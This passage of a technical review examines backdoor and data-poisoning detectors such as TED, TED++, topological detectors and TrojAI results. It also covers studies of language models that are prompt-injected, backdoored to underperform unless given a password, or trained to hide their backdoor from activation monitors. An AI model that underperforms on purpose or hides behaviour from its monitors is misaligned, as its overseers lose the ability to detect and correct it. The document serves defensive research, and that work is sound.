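- "Target mapping" breaks the assumption that a trigger has only one target class.

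The published attacks Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch use the first two. They make triggered inputs hard to separate from clean ones, both in a single layer and in TED's rank lists.

*TED-LaST* first criticises TED for fitting one outlier detector to the rank lists of all classes, which makes the detector accept a wide range of lists as normal. Suppose that clean stop signs almost always have the ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, while clean speed-limit signs, which look much like one another, often start at 5 or 6. A triggered input that the model classifies as a stop sign might have the ranks 5, 4, 1, 1. A detector fitted to both classes would accept this list as normal, but one fitted only to stop signs would flag it.

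TED-LaST therefore fits a separate detector for each class and uses the one for the class the model predicts. Its developers call this label supervision. In their tests, a detector trained only on the predicted class had the highest AUC, and adding examples of just one unrelated class caused the largest drop.

Separate detectors for each class need more clean data. TED-LaST uses 200 examples per class, ten times as many as TED used on CIFAR-10. With only 20, each detector would have to learn the normal pattern across about 20 layers from 20 rank lists.

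The second weakness is that TED gives every layer equal weight. If a triggered input's ranks are only slightly unusual, ordinary variation in layers that separate the classes poorly can hide the anomaly. TED-LaST gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well, as measured by modularity.

To compute modularity for one class at one layer, TED-LaST builds a k-nearest-neighbour graph of the reference examples, with k equal to the square root of their number. It then divides the examples into two groups, those that the model assigns to the class and all the others. The modularity is

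Q = sum over both groups i of [ E_i/m − γ · (k_i/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, E_i is the number of edges inside group i, and k_i is the sum of its points' degrees (a point's degree is its number of edges). The resolution parameter γ is normally 1. The first term is the share of edges inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the edges were placed at random without changing any point's degree. The formula in *TED-LaST* has m multiplied by E_i in the first term, which is presumably a misprint, since modularity is a difference between two shares.

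For example, take a graph with 12 edges at each of three layers:

| Layer | Edges inside each group | Edges between groups | Modularity | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |

The weights come from rescaling the modularities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

w = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

TED-LaST multiplies each rank by its layer's weight before it looks for outliers. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the ranks 6, 5, 2 become 0, 2.5, 2, and the ranks 1, 1, 1 of a typical clean input become 0, 0.5, 1. The weights helped most with triggered inputs whose ranks changed least between layers. However, the layer with the lowest modularity always gets a weight of zero, so TED-LaST cannot detect an attack that affects the ranks only in that layer.

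### How much TED-LaST improves on TED

The main tests compared TED-LaST with TED and three other detectors: SCAn; STRIP, which overlays other images on the input and checks whether the prediction changes; and TeCo, which checks how predictions respond to corruptions such as blur. The tests used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images per dataset, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged inputs that are triggered (precision) with the true positive rate. "All three techniques" refers to the version in which the target depends on the source class.

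| F1 (%) | STRIP | SCAn | TeCo | TED | TED-LaST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, plain backdoor | 97.3 | 86.5 | 29.1 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 8.2 | none caught | 64.6 | 69.4 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 1.9 | none caught | 2.5 | 79.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, all three techniques | 13.1 | 37.5 | 1.9 | 67.1 | 91.0 |
| GTSRB, plain backdoor | 87.3 | 79.3 | 57.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
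| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 11.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 6.8 | 50.8 | 8.9 | 60.1 | 98.0 |
| GTSRB, all three techniques | 0.4 | 95.2 | 12.0 | 95.1 | 97.2 |

The improvement is large on CIFAR-10. Under Adap-Blend, the reported precision and F1 imply that TED caught about 57% of the triggered images and TED-LaST about 93%, with slightly fewer false alarms. On GTSRB, the improvement is large only for Adap-Patch, where the share caught rose from about 45% to almost 100%. In twelve further GTSRB tests, covering the plain backdoor and combinations of the three techniques, TED-LaST's F1 was never more than 2.1 points above TED's.

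Some of the CIFAR-10 attacks also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images, which was 86.4% with the plain backdoor but about 79% with all three techniques. A buyer might reject such a model for its poor accuracy alone. The combined attack succeeded on 79% to 84% of triggered images. On GTSRB, the combined attacks succeeded every time and left accuracy at 97% or higher, so they are the more realistic threat, and TED already handled them well.

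TED-LaST also scored between 87.1% and 98.1% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The test included no other detectors, so it shows that the method works with larger images and more classes, but not whether it outperforms TED on them.

None of these attacks targeted TED-LaST itself, and its developers did not test an adaptive attack that did. TED-LaST assumes that a triggered input stands out from clean inputs of the predicted class in the layers with high weights, and an adaptive attack would have to break that assumption.

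### TED++: a tube around each class

Ranks do not measure how far away a neighbour is, and separate detectors and layer weights do not solve this problem. TED++, which Le and colleagues published in October 2025, addresses it.

Le and colleagues assume that the clean activations of a class at a given layer lie on or near a submanifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a layer with 512 activations may place all its cats near a curved surface with perhaps 20 dimensions. The tubular neighbourhood, or tube, consists of every point within some radius τ of that surface:

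T = { z : distance from z to the surface ≤ τ }

With only a few clean examples, the defender cannot reconstruct the surface, so TED++ measures distances to the examples instead. For each new input, it does the following at every layer:

1. Find the nearest reference example of the predicted class.
2. Estimate the radius τ from the distances between nearby clean examples of the same class.
3. If the nearest example is farther away than τ, replace the input's rank with the worst possible one, which equals the total number of reference examples.
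4. Otherwise, keep the rank that TED would give.

An outlier detector based on PCA then scores the adjusted list, as in TED.

Suppose there are 50 reference examples and clean zeros in some layer lie within 8 units of one another. A marked nine lies 40 units from the nearest zero but farther from everything else. TED gives it a rank of 1, and TED++ gives it 50. The adjustment restores some of the distance information that ranks discard. It also works across layers of different scale, because multiplying a layer's activations by ten multiplies both the distance and the radius by ten.

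The published formula for the radius fails when each class has only two examples. For each class, it takes the half of the examples nearest to the input and finds the distance between the two that are farthest apart. The radius is the largest of these distances over all classes. With two examples per class, half is a single example, so the radius is zero and almost every input falls outside the tube. Yet Le and colleagues report good results with two examples per class, so they probably used the rule they describe later in the paper, which measures the distance from the nearest example to its own neighbours.

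### Results with few clean examples

TED++'s main advantage is that it needs little clean data. Le and colleagues tested it against nine attacks, including Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and SSDT. The table shows the average AUC across all nine attacks.

| Clean examples per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | GTSRB, TED | GTSRB, TED++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
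| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

TED becomes unreliable with two examples per class. Against one attack on GTSRB, its AUC was 0.14, far below chance, meaning TED usually rated triggered images as more normal than clean ones. TED++ also loses accuracy with fewer examples, but much more slowly. With five examples per class on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it averaged an AUC of 0.892 over four attacks, compared with 0.694 for TED.

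TED++ does not improve on TED against every attack. On GTSRB, TED had a higher AUC against SSDT at all four sample sizes. With five examples per class, TED scored 0.9996 and TED++ scored 0.958.

The comparison with *IBD-PSC*, the other leading input screen, is also mixed. With five examples per class, TED++ had a higher average AUC on CIFAR-10 (0.967 against 0.888), but IBD-PSC did better against five of the nine attacks. Its average was lower mainly because it failed completely against SSDT. Le and colleagues claim a gain of up to 14% over the next-best method. That figure is the relative gain over IBD-PSC on GTSRB, but the next-best method there was TED, over which the gain was 5.6%.

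The tests seem to have been small. All 72 CIFAR-10 AUCs behind the table are multiples of 0.0004, which is consistent with testing on 50 triggered and 50 clean images, since these form 2,500 pairs. With so few images, an AUC of 0.93 is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.05. The large gap between TED and TED++ on CIFAR-10 is still convincing, but most differences of a few hundredths on a single attack are not. Some of the printed averages are also wrong. The nine F1 scores for TED++ on CIFAR-10 average 0.921, not the printed 0.958, and those for TED average 0.593, not 0.694.

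TED++ can work even when some classes have no clean examples. If the model predicts a class that is missing from the reference set, TED++ uses the most likely class that is present. With 40% of classes missing, the average AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.958 to 0.869 on GTSRB. The substitution could fail when the missing class is the attacker's target. For example, if the target is zero and the reference set has no zeros, TED++ might compare a marked nine with other nines, and the marked nine's ranks would look normal.

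Le and colleagues argue that a poisoned input's path through the network inherently differs from a clean input's. Their experiments don't establish this, because none of the nine attacks they tested was designed to evade TED++. An attack that was would have to keep triggered inputs inside the target class's tube at every layer. Mo and colleagues had acknowledged that a similar attack might be possible against TED, and nobody has shown that such attacks are impossible.

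### Overlapping authors and conflicting results

Wei Luo and Leo Yu Zhang co-wrote all four papers, on TED, TED-LaST, TED++ and IBD-PSC. Five of the six people who wrote *TED-LaST* had worked on TED. Most of the evidence for this family of detectors therefore comes from connected researchers, who chose the attacks, the networks and the rival methods. This is normal when a group develops its own idea, but the later papers do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

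The overlap makes some results more doubtful than others. These researchers know how to run TED, so its failures in their tests are unlikely to come from careless use. But they also have a reason to present the older method as weak and the new one as strong, so other groups need to confirm the size of each improvement.

Even the connected papers disagree about which attacks TED detects poorly. On GTSRB, *TED-LaST* reports that TED has an F1 of 95.4% against Adap-Blend and 60.1% against Adap-Patch. Le and colleagues report almost the reverse, 63.0% and 91.5%. They used a different network and five clean examples per class instead of 200, which may explain the difference. If so, neither paper's ranking of the attacks holds for TED in general. Le and colleagues do not compare TED++ with TED-LaST, so it is unclear which revision is better.

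### Tests by other groups

Independent tests are fewer and less favourable. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 existing defences, including TED, on poisoned training data with unequal class sizes. In their most unequal datasets, the largest class has 200 times as many examples as the smallest, and the attacker makes examples from small classes look like members of a large one. TED found 80.6% to 100% of the poisoned examples in balanced data, but only 12.7% to 50.4% in the most unequal datasets.

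Lin and colleagues attribute the general decline of existing defences to their reliance on statistics of whole classes, which become unreliable when a class has few examples. TED probably declines because a network trained on few examples of a class does not learn to group them well, so a triggered image from that class has no clear group to leave as it moves towards the target class. Lin and colleagues were promoting their own detector, so they had no special reason to get the best out of TED. Still, its results on balanced classes suggest that they ran it competently, and unequal classes are common in practice.

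TED++ has had one outside test, in the study of forecasting models by Nguyen and colleagues. On traffic data, TED++ scored 0.499 and 0.513 against two attacks, where 0.5 means no net benefit. TED scored 0.528 and 0.495, so the tube added in TED++ made no useful difference. An older filter that doesn't use neighbour ranks scored 0.502 and 0.539, so the weakness is not specific to neighbour ranks. The test is not entirely independent, because Yiming Li, who co-wrote the study, also worked on IBD-PSC with Luo and Zhang. No outside group seems to have tested TED++ or TED-LaST on image classification.

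TED did worst against an attack that breaks the assumption that a backdoor enters during training. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) studies backdoors that appear when someone compresses a finished model by storing its weights with fewer bits. TED recognised only 9.9% of the triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and 5.8% on TinyImageNet. If its threshold allowed the usual 5% of false alarms, this is little better than flagging inputs at random. The suggested explanation is that compression spreads the backdoor's influence over all the layers, so the features differ from those of a backdoor learned in training. The attack isn't data poisoning, but the result matters because TED is meant for someone who receives a finished model and doesn't know how a backdoor might have got into it.

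## Finding poisoned models from the shape of their activations

TED and its revisions work only once an input arrives. The detector Zheng and colleagues built in 2021 checks the model itself, using the shape of the correlations between its neurons.

### From activations to a verdict

The detector works in six steps:

1. Run a set of inputs through the model and record every neuron's activation on each one. With n inputs, each neuron has a list of n numbers.
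2. Compute the correlation ρ between the lists of every pair of neurons, including pairs in distant layers.
3. Use 1 − ρ as the distance between the two neurons. It is 0 for neurons that always rise and fall together, 1 for unrelated neurons and 2 for exact opposites.
4. Compute the persistence diagrams of the neurons for components and loops.
5. Reduce the diagrams to 12 numbers, such as the lifespan of the longest-lived loop and the average death of the components.
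6. Pass the 12 numbers to a small neural network that has learned from other models, each labelled clean or poisoned.

Two neurons can be close by this measure even if no weight connects them directly. This matters because a backdoor may link neurons that are many layers apart.

Four neurons, one in each of four successive layers, show how such a tie produces a loop. The numbers are made up for illustration.

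| Pair of neurons | Distance in the clean model | Distance in the poisoned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjacent layers (1–2, 2–3, 3–4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two layers apart (1–3, 2–4) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First and last layer (1–4) | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In the poisoned model, four edges appear at scale 0.4 and form a loop. The loop lasts until 0.7, when the other two edges appear and triangles fill it. In the clean model, the edges at 0.4 form an open chain. Every later edge completes a triangle as soon as it appears, so no loop forms.

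### The short cut between shallow and deep layers

To see whether real networks differ in this way, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18 models on clean MNIST digits and another 70 on a backdoored version. Both groups did equally well on ordinary test images. The researchers then ran clean and triggered images through all 140 models and compared the diagrams.

Two differences were significant at the 1% level. Components died earlier in the poisoned models, which means that their neurons were more strongly correlated on average. The longest-lived loop also lasted longer. In poisoned models, that loop often contained an edge between a shallow layer and a deep one, which the researchers hardly ever found in clean models.

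They call this edge a short cut and compare it to a reflex arc, the nerve path that pulls a hand away from a hot stove before the brain responds. A trigger is usually a small local pattern, so neurons in the shallow layers can recognise it. The model has to change its answer whenever the trigger is present, so some neurons near the output come to depend heavily on those shallow ones.

The explanation is plausible, but it does not describe most of the poisoned models. In the appendix to their preprint, Zheng and colleagues measured the length of edges by how many layers they cross, using only triggered images. For each model, they averaged the longest edge from each of the 500 most persistent loops. This average was greater in poisoned models (p = 0.017), but only about 10 of the 70 had short cuts that were clearly long. If a detector based on the short cut alone separated those 10 perfectly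 from clean models but could not distinguish the other 60, its AUC would be about 0.57. The edges that merge components gave a stronger result (p < 0.001), so the general rise in correlation may be more useful for detection than the loops.

### Two theorems and a sample size

Zheng and colleagues support the method with two mathematical results. The first shows that a poisoned model can have a different diagram from a clean one. It uses two clusters of clean artificial data and two more made by adding a trigger to the clean ones. The researchers specify the weights of two small networks, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. One classifies the clean data almost perfectly. The other does the same for the poisoned data, but gets at least half of the examples wrong if the triggered ones keep their correct labels. According to the proposition, the bottleneck distance between the two networks'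 loop diagrams is at least 0.9.

That figure seems to be twice what it should be. In the clean network, the eight hidden neurons form two groups of identical neurons, so there are no loops. In the poisoned network, four neurons each detect one half of the plane and the other four each detect one quarter. Each quarter overlaps two halves, which arranges the eight neurons in a ring. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the ring closes at a distance of 0.42 and fills in at 1.33, so the loop has a lifespan of 0.91. The clean network's diagram has no loop to match it, so the bottleneck distance is half the lifespan, about 0.46. The diagrams still differ, but the result covers only two networks with hand-picked weights, and Zheng and colleagues present it only as a demonstration that such a difference is possible.

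The second result concerns how many inputs the defender needs. Suppose the defender examines N models with at most m neurons each, and wants every diagram to be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem requires the following number of independent inputs per model:

n ≥ 16 R⁶ (ln N + 2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (r⁴ ε²)

If correlation is based on the product of two activations, R is an upper limit on the size of that product and r is a lower limit on every neuron's average squared activation. The proof first shows that, with this many inputs, every estimated correlation is probably within ε of its true value. The stability theorem then implies that no birth or death moves by more than ε.

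For one model with 1,000 neurons, an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and R = r = 1, the bracketed term is 0 + 13.8 + 3.0 = 16.8. Multiplying by 16 and dividing by 0.01 gives about 26,900 inputs. This is the most favourable choice of R and r, because r cannot exceed R. Halving r multiplies the requirement by 16, to about 430,000 inputs. A neuron that is nearly always off has a very small r. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer inputs may be enough in practice.

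A defender with a handful of clean images has far fewer than that number. Zheng and colleagues therefore make many copies of each image and set one random pixel in each copy to a random value. Each copy is almost identical to its original, so the copies are not independent, and the theorem doesn't apply to them as samples of ordinary images. At best, it would guarantee the correct diagram for one-pixel changes to those few images, but the defender wants the diagram for ordinary images.

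The case for using the copies is therefore experimental. When the researchers repeated the comparison of 70 clean and 70 poisoned models with perturbed images instead of triggered ones, both differences remained significant. This is encouraging because the defender does not have the trigger.

### Accuracy on synthetic and competition models

For the main tests, Zheng and colleagues trained sets of 120 or 140 models, half of them poisoned. In four sets, the attacker put the trigger on images from one class and relabelled them, with a poisoning rate of 20%. A fifth set used a clean-label attack. The team also used models from Round 1 of TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection. Those models classify artificial traffic signs, and the poisoned ones were trained on data in which 5% to 50% of the images carried a coloured polygon.

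The AUCs in the table come from the NeurIPS proceedings version and match the preprint wherever both report a result. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes a model's predictions. DFTND compares how a model represents clean and adversarially altered inputs, and ULP learns a set of test images and uses a model's outputs on them to detect poisoning. The "correlation only" baseline trains a classifier on simple statistics of the same correlation matrix, without topology.

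| Models | Neural Cleanse | DFTND | ULP | Correlation only | Topological detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
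| TrojAI Round 1, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | not reported | 0.87 |
| TrojAI Round 1, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | not reported | 0.69 |

The comparison with "correlation only" is the most informative, because both methods start from the same data. In the first four rows, topology raises the AUC by 0.16 to 0.42. On the clean-label models it adds nothing, because the simple statistics already separate the two groups perfectly. Unfortunately, the TrojAI rows, where the models come from someone else and the task is harder, lack this baseline.

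The other three baselines are weaker evidence. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on every class, which put it at a disadvantage against a trigger that works on only one. It still scored no better than 0.56 on TrojAI, where the triggers do work on every class, but the researchers ran it there with its default settings. To save time, they also gave DFTND and ULP only part of the available models. A well-tuned baseline might have come closer.

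The test sets were also small. The researchers trained the detector on 80% of each synthetic set and tested it on the remaining 24 to 28 models. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The AUC varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between runs on the first four sets. The lead over the other methods is therefore too large to be chance, but the exact values are uncertain.

The detector performed poorly on the TrojAI DenseNets, with 62% accuracy against 63% for ULP, possibly because a DenseNet feeds the output of early layers directly into later ones. Clean DenseNets may therefore already have strong correlations between distant layers, which would make a short cut harder to notice. Zheng and colleagues give no results for InceptionV3, the third architecture in Round 1.

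Training the detector requires a collection of labelled models. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this meant 96 networks, half of them deliberately poisoned. The experiments do not show whether a detector trained on one architecture or type of trigger works on another. This approach could be practical for a company that screens many similar models, but probably not for someone with a single downloaded network. The topological analysis is quick by comparison, with the main computation taking 28 seconds on average for 1,496 neurons.

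### The same loops under other attacks and without an attacker

A later study by a different group gives a better idea of which attacks leave this trace. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) trained 70 ResNet-18 models on clean CIFAR-10 data and another 70 for each of eight backdoor attacks. They built the diagrams the same way and averaged the lifespans of each model's five longest-lived loops.

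The last column of the table estimates how well this number alone would separate poisoned models from clean ones. The estimate is based on the printed averages and standard deviations and assumes that each group is normally distributed.

| Attack | Average lifespan of the five longest-lived loops | Estimated AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.099 | – |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 0.108 | 0.58 |
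| Blended (faint overlaid pattern) | 0.119 | 0.70 |
| PhysicalBA (trigger that survives being photographed) | 0.127 | 0.77 |
| Refool (fake reflections) | 0.138 | 0.80 |
| ISSBA (invisible, different for each image) | 0.155 | 0.94 |
| IAD (generated for each image) | 0.164 | 0.94 |
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 0.176 | 0.97 |
| Label-Consistent (clean-label) | 0.195 | 0.99 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that almost all the attacks leave a topological signature. The averages differ in the same direction for all eight attacks, which supports this conclusion. But it is much easier to show that averages differ than to tell whether one model is poisoned. For WaNet, the difference in the printed figures isn't significant at the 5% level, although the backdoor worked on 98.6% of triggered images. An attacker could therefore choose a trigger that barely shows up in the loops, and nobody seems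 to have tested an adaptive attack on this kind of detector.

Differences in training may explain part of the pattern. Models with the ISSBA, IAD and PhysicalBA backdoors reached 93.5% to 94.4% accuracy on ordinary images, while the clean models reached 91.5%. Poisoning doesn't normally improve accuracy, so these models were probably trained with different settings from the clean ones, which could also affect the loops.

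The gaps are also small compared with the error allowed in the sample-size calculation. If no birth or death moves by more than 0.1, a loop's lifespan can still change by up to 0.2, and the largest gap in the table is only 0.096. Reducing the allowed error to 0.02 would raise the requirement from 26,900 inputs to about 670,000. The experiments show that useful differences remain with fewer inputs, which the theorem can't explain.

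*Be Persistent* also covers "unlearnable" data, an unusual form of poisoning in which the owner of some images protects them by adding invisible changes, so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary images. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested six ways of making it, again with 70 models each. On ResNet-18, the average lifespan of all the loops was 0.022 for clean models and between 0.028 and 0.044 for models trained on unlearnable data.

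On DenseNet-121, the average fell for four of the six methods and rose for the other two. A detector trained on ResNets to flag long-lived loops would therefore rate those four kinds of poisoned DenseNet as less likely to be poisoned than clean ones. The Wasserstein distance from a clean model's diagram was more consistent, rising for every method on both networks, but using it requires a trusted model with the same architecture, which most people who download a network don't have. The models trained on unlearnable data classified only 13% to 24% of ordinary test images correctly, so a defender could reject them without using topology.

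A third experiment suggests how false alarms could arise. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained face classifiers for ten attributes, such as blonde hair, and compared ordinary models with models trained to rely less on gender. The ordinary models had longer-lived loops for all ten attributes. For blonde hair, the average lifetime was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for the less biased models. No attacker was involved. The ordinary models had learned that most blonde people in the data were women.

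Long-lived loops therefore seem to indicate that a model relies on some easy feature, however that feature got into the data. This makes them useful for studying shortcuts in general, but a defence that looks for them may also flag a biased model that nobody poisoned.

### Using topology to reconstruct the trigger

In *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (ICLR 2022), Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021) try to recover the trigger itself, an approach called trigger inversion. They apply persistent homology to the shape of the trigger instead of to the neurons.

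In inversion, the defender tries to recover the attacker's trigger by taking a clean image x and searching for a mask m and a pattern δ such that the model misclassifies (1 − m)x + mδ. The number of possible patterns is enormous, and many scattered, noise-like changes can fool a clean model too. Hu and colleagues narrow the search by favouring patterns that form few separate pieces, such as a sticker or a patch.

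The number of pieces can't directly guide a gradient search, because it jumps from one whole number to the next. Persistent homology provides a quantity that changes smoothly. It lowers a threshold from 1 to 0 and keeps all the pixels whose mask value is above it. An island of pixels appears at its peak value and dies when it merges with an island that appeared earlier. Suppose one island peaks at 0.9 and another at 0.6, and the mask value along the best path between them never drops below 0.1. The second island appears at 0.6 and dies at 0.1, so its lifespan is 0.5. A penalty on that lifespan pushes the search to lower the second peak or raise the low point between the islands, and either change brings the mask closer to a single piece.

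The search runs several times, with a second penalty that makes each new candidate different from the earlier ones. This helps when the defender does not know the target class. The method then describes each candidate by its shape, colour, topology and ability to change predictions, and passes those features to a classifier trained on labelled models.

The abstract of *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* reports substantially better detection on both synthetic and TrojAI models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), adds that the method, now called TopoTrigger, did significantly better than other published work of the time on Rounds 1 and 4. Removing either penalty made detection worse, so the topological penalty contributes. Accuracy also rose by about 10% for each tenfold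 increase in the number of training models, so the size of the model collection is again important.

This assessment is not independent. Chao Chen co-wrote the papers on both topological detectors and appears in the final report as a member of one of the competing teams. The report also describes TopoTrigger in its developers' own voice.

The prior suits patches, but other triggers can break its assumption. The clean-label attack that Zheng and colleagues tested puts a mark in each corner of the image, so the true trigger has four pieces and the penalty steers the search away from it. A faint pattern over the whole image, as in the Blended attack, may form one piece but is not compact. TrojAI itself included Instagram-style filters as triggers, and these have no separate patch to find.

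Reconstructing a trigger can give more direct evidence of a vulnerability than classifying a diagram, because a defender can add the recovered pattern to fresh images and see whether the model's answers change. A long loop among the neurons may suggest which neurons to examine, but it doesn't reveal the trigger needed for this test.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The programme began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors, which the organisers scored on hidden sets of models. The organisers focused on finished models and excluded methods that look for poisoned examples in a dataset, so the results don't show how well filters such as TopoFilter work.

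In their January 2026 summary of the work, Reese and colleagues identify two main strategies, neither based on correlations between neurons. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters. It is fast and worked best on small models for which the defender had reference sets, but it became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew. TopoTrigger is a form of trigger inversion, so this version of the topological idea uses the strategy that proved most productive in the programme.

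Several of the programme's conclusions about other methods are also relevant to Zheng and colleagues' detector. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language and needed extensive changes. A classifier that learns from labelled models needs a large and varied collection, or it may overfit to the models it has seen. The programme gave this warning about weight analysis, but the topological detector also learns from labelled models, and its published tests used far fewer than a varied collection would require.

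Reese and colleagues also found that many models develop "natural Trojans". For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, which an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. This agrees with the face experiment in *Be Persistent*. From a security standpoint, an alarm on such a model isn't entirely false, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the training data.

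Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because the number of possible text inputs is so large and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Reconstructing a patch of pixels, as TopoTrigger does, has no simple counterpart in these models.

### Persistent homology in language models

Researchers have nevertheless begun to study the shape of language-model activations. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied two attacks on six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The first was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. This attack happens while the model is in use and needs no poisoned training data. The second was backdoor fine-tuning, in which further training plants a hidden behaviour.

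Zheng and colleagues treat each neuron as a point. In their main analysis, Fay and colleagues instead treat each prompt as a point, represented by the model's activations at the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word). They draw 64 batches of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 batches of 4,096 attacked ones, and compute persistence diagrams for components and loops at each layer. They then describe each batch with 41 statistics, remove those that largely duplicate others, and train logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the rest.

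Attacked prompts produced components that died later, and fewer but longer-lasting loops. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression" because the structure becomes less varied, with a few large loops replacing many small ones. The name is slightly confusing, since the later deaths mean that the points are more spread out. The pattern was mostly the same across the six models under prompt injection, although the number of loops showed no clear trend in the largest model, and some measures reversed in the last layer of two others.

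The classifier separated clean batches from attacked ones perfectly at every layer, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. The prompt-injection dataset has just over 62,000 examples, while 64 batches of 4,096 contain about 262,000. The same prompts must therefore appear in many batches, including both training and test batches. An average over 4,096 prompts also varies very little, so even a slight difference between the two kinds of prompt would separate the batches.

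Simpler methods perform about as well on the harder task of classifying individual prompts. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a single direction that separates two groups, was 99.5% accurate in the first layer of Mistral 7B and 100% accurate in the other four layers reported. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can separate the prompts. They aim to describe how the two groups differ in shape, and their work is better read as a description than as a detector.

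The backdoor experiment is more relevant to data poisoning. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions so that the models underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They compared activations with and without the password and reported the same compression.

Both sets of activations come from the same backdoored model, so the experiment doesn't show how a backdoored model differs from a clean one. A defender would need to know the password to repeat the comparison, and a defender who knows it can just try it on the model. Some of the difference may also come from the extra words in the prompt, whether or not they unlock anything.

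Batching also makes it hard to screen training data this way. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a batch of 4,096 examples contains about 41 poisoned ones. The average death of the components depends on all 4,096 points, so 41 unusual points would barely change it. Fay and colleagues compared entirely clean batches with entirely attacked ones, which is the easiest case.

A second analysis in the same study comes closer to a usable check because it gives one diagram per prompt instead of one per batch. For a single prompt and two neighbouring layers, Fay and colleagues plot each neuron as a point, with its activation in one layer as the horizontal coordinate and its activation in the next as the vertical. Most points lie near the diagonal, and loops form where many neurons' activations change between the layers. In Mistral 7B, clean and attacked prompts differed on average, most clearly from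 about layer 12 onwards. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how neurons in one layer are matched to neurons in the next.

They also found a way to choose layers without labelled attacks. The layers where the loops varied most across all prompts tended to be those where clean and attacked prompts differed most, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This could help someone design an input screen, but in this analysis they reported average differences between 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked prompts, and gave no true or false positive rates for individual prompts.

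Nobody seems to have turned these findings into a detector of poisoned language models since then, and recent work on other detectors suggests that doing so would be difficult. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests detectors on a language model that was trained to hide its backdoor, with a penalty for any separation between the activations of clean and triggered inputs. Two detectors that look for unusual activations performed near chance on this model, although they had scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. A detector that does not depend on activation patterns still found the triggered inputs almost perfectly.

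The hidden backdoor might also evade a topological detector, although neither of the detectors that failed used persistent homology. It removes the latent separability that Fay and colleagues' main analysis depends on. If training makes clean and triggered activations nearly alike, their persistence diagrams will be nearly alike too. As with SSDT, the attacker must control the training.

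## Comparison with other ways of filtering training data

Developers can also filter training data without topology. The best-known filters begin much as TopoFilter does. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, records its representation of every training example, and examines one class at a time. The filters use different tests for which examples don't belong. The developer then deletes the examples that fail and trains a new network on the rest.

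### Splitting each class into two clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a poisoned network calls a genuine zero "0" because it looks like a zero, and calls a marked nine "0" because it looks like a nine with a mark. The activations should differ accordingly. Activation clustering looks for that difference in three steps:

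1. For each class, take the activations of the last hidden layer and compress them to a few dimensions.
2. Run k-means with k = 2, which divides the points into two clusters so that each point lies close to the average of its own cluster.
3. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

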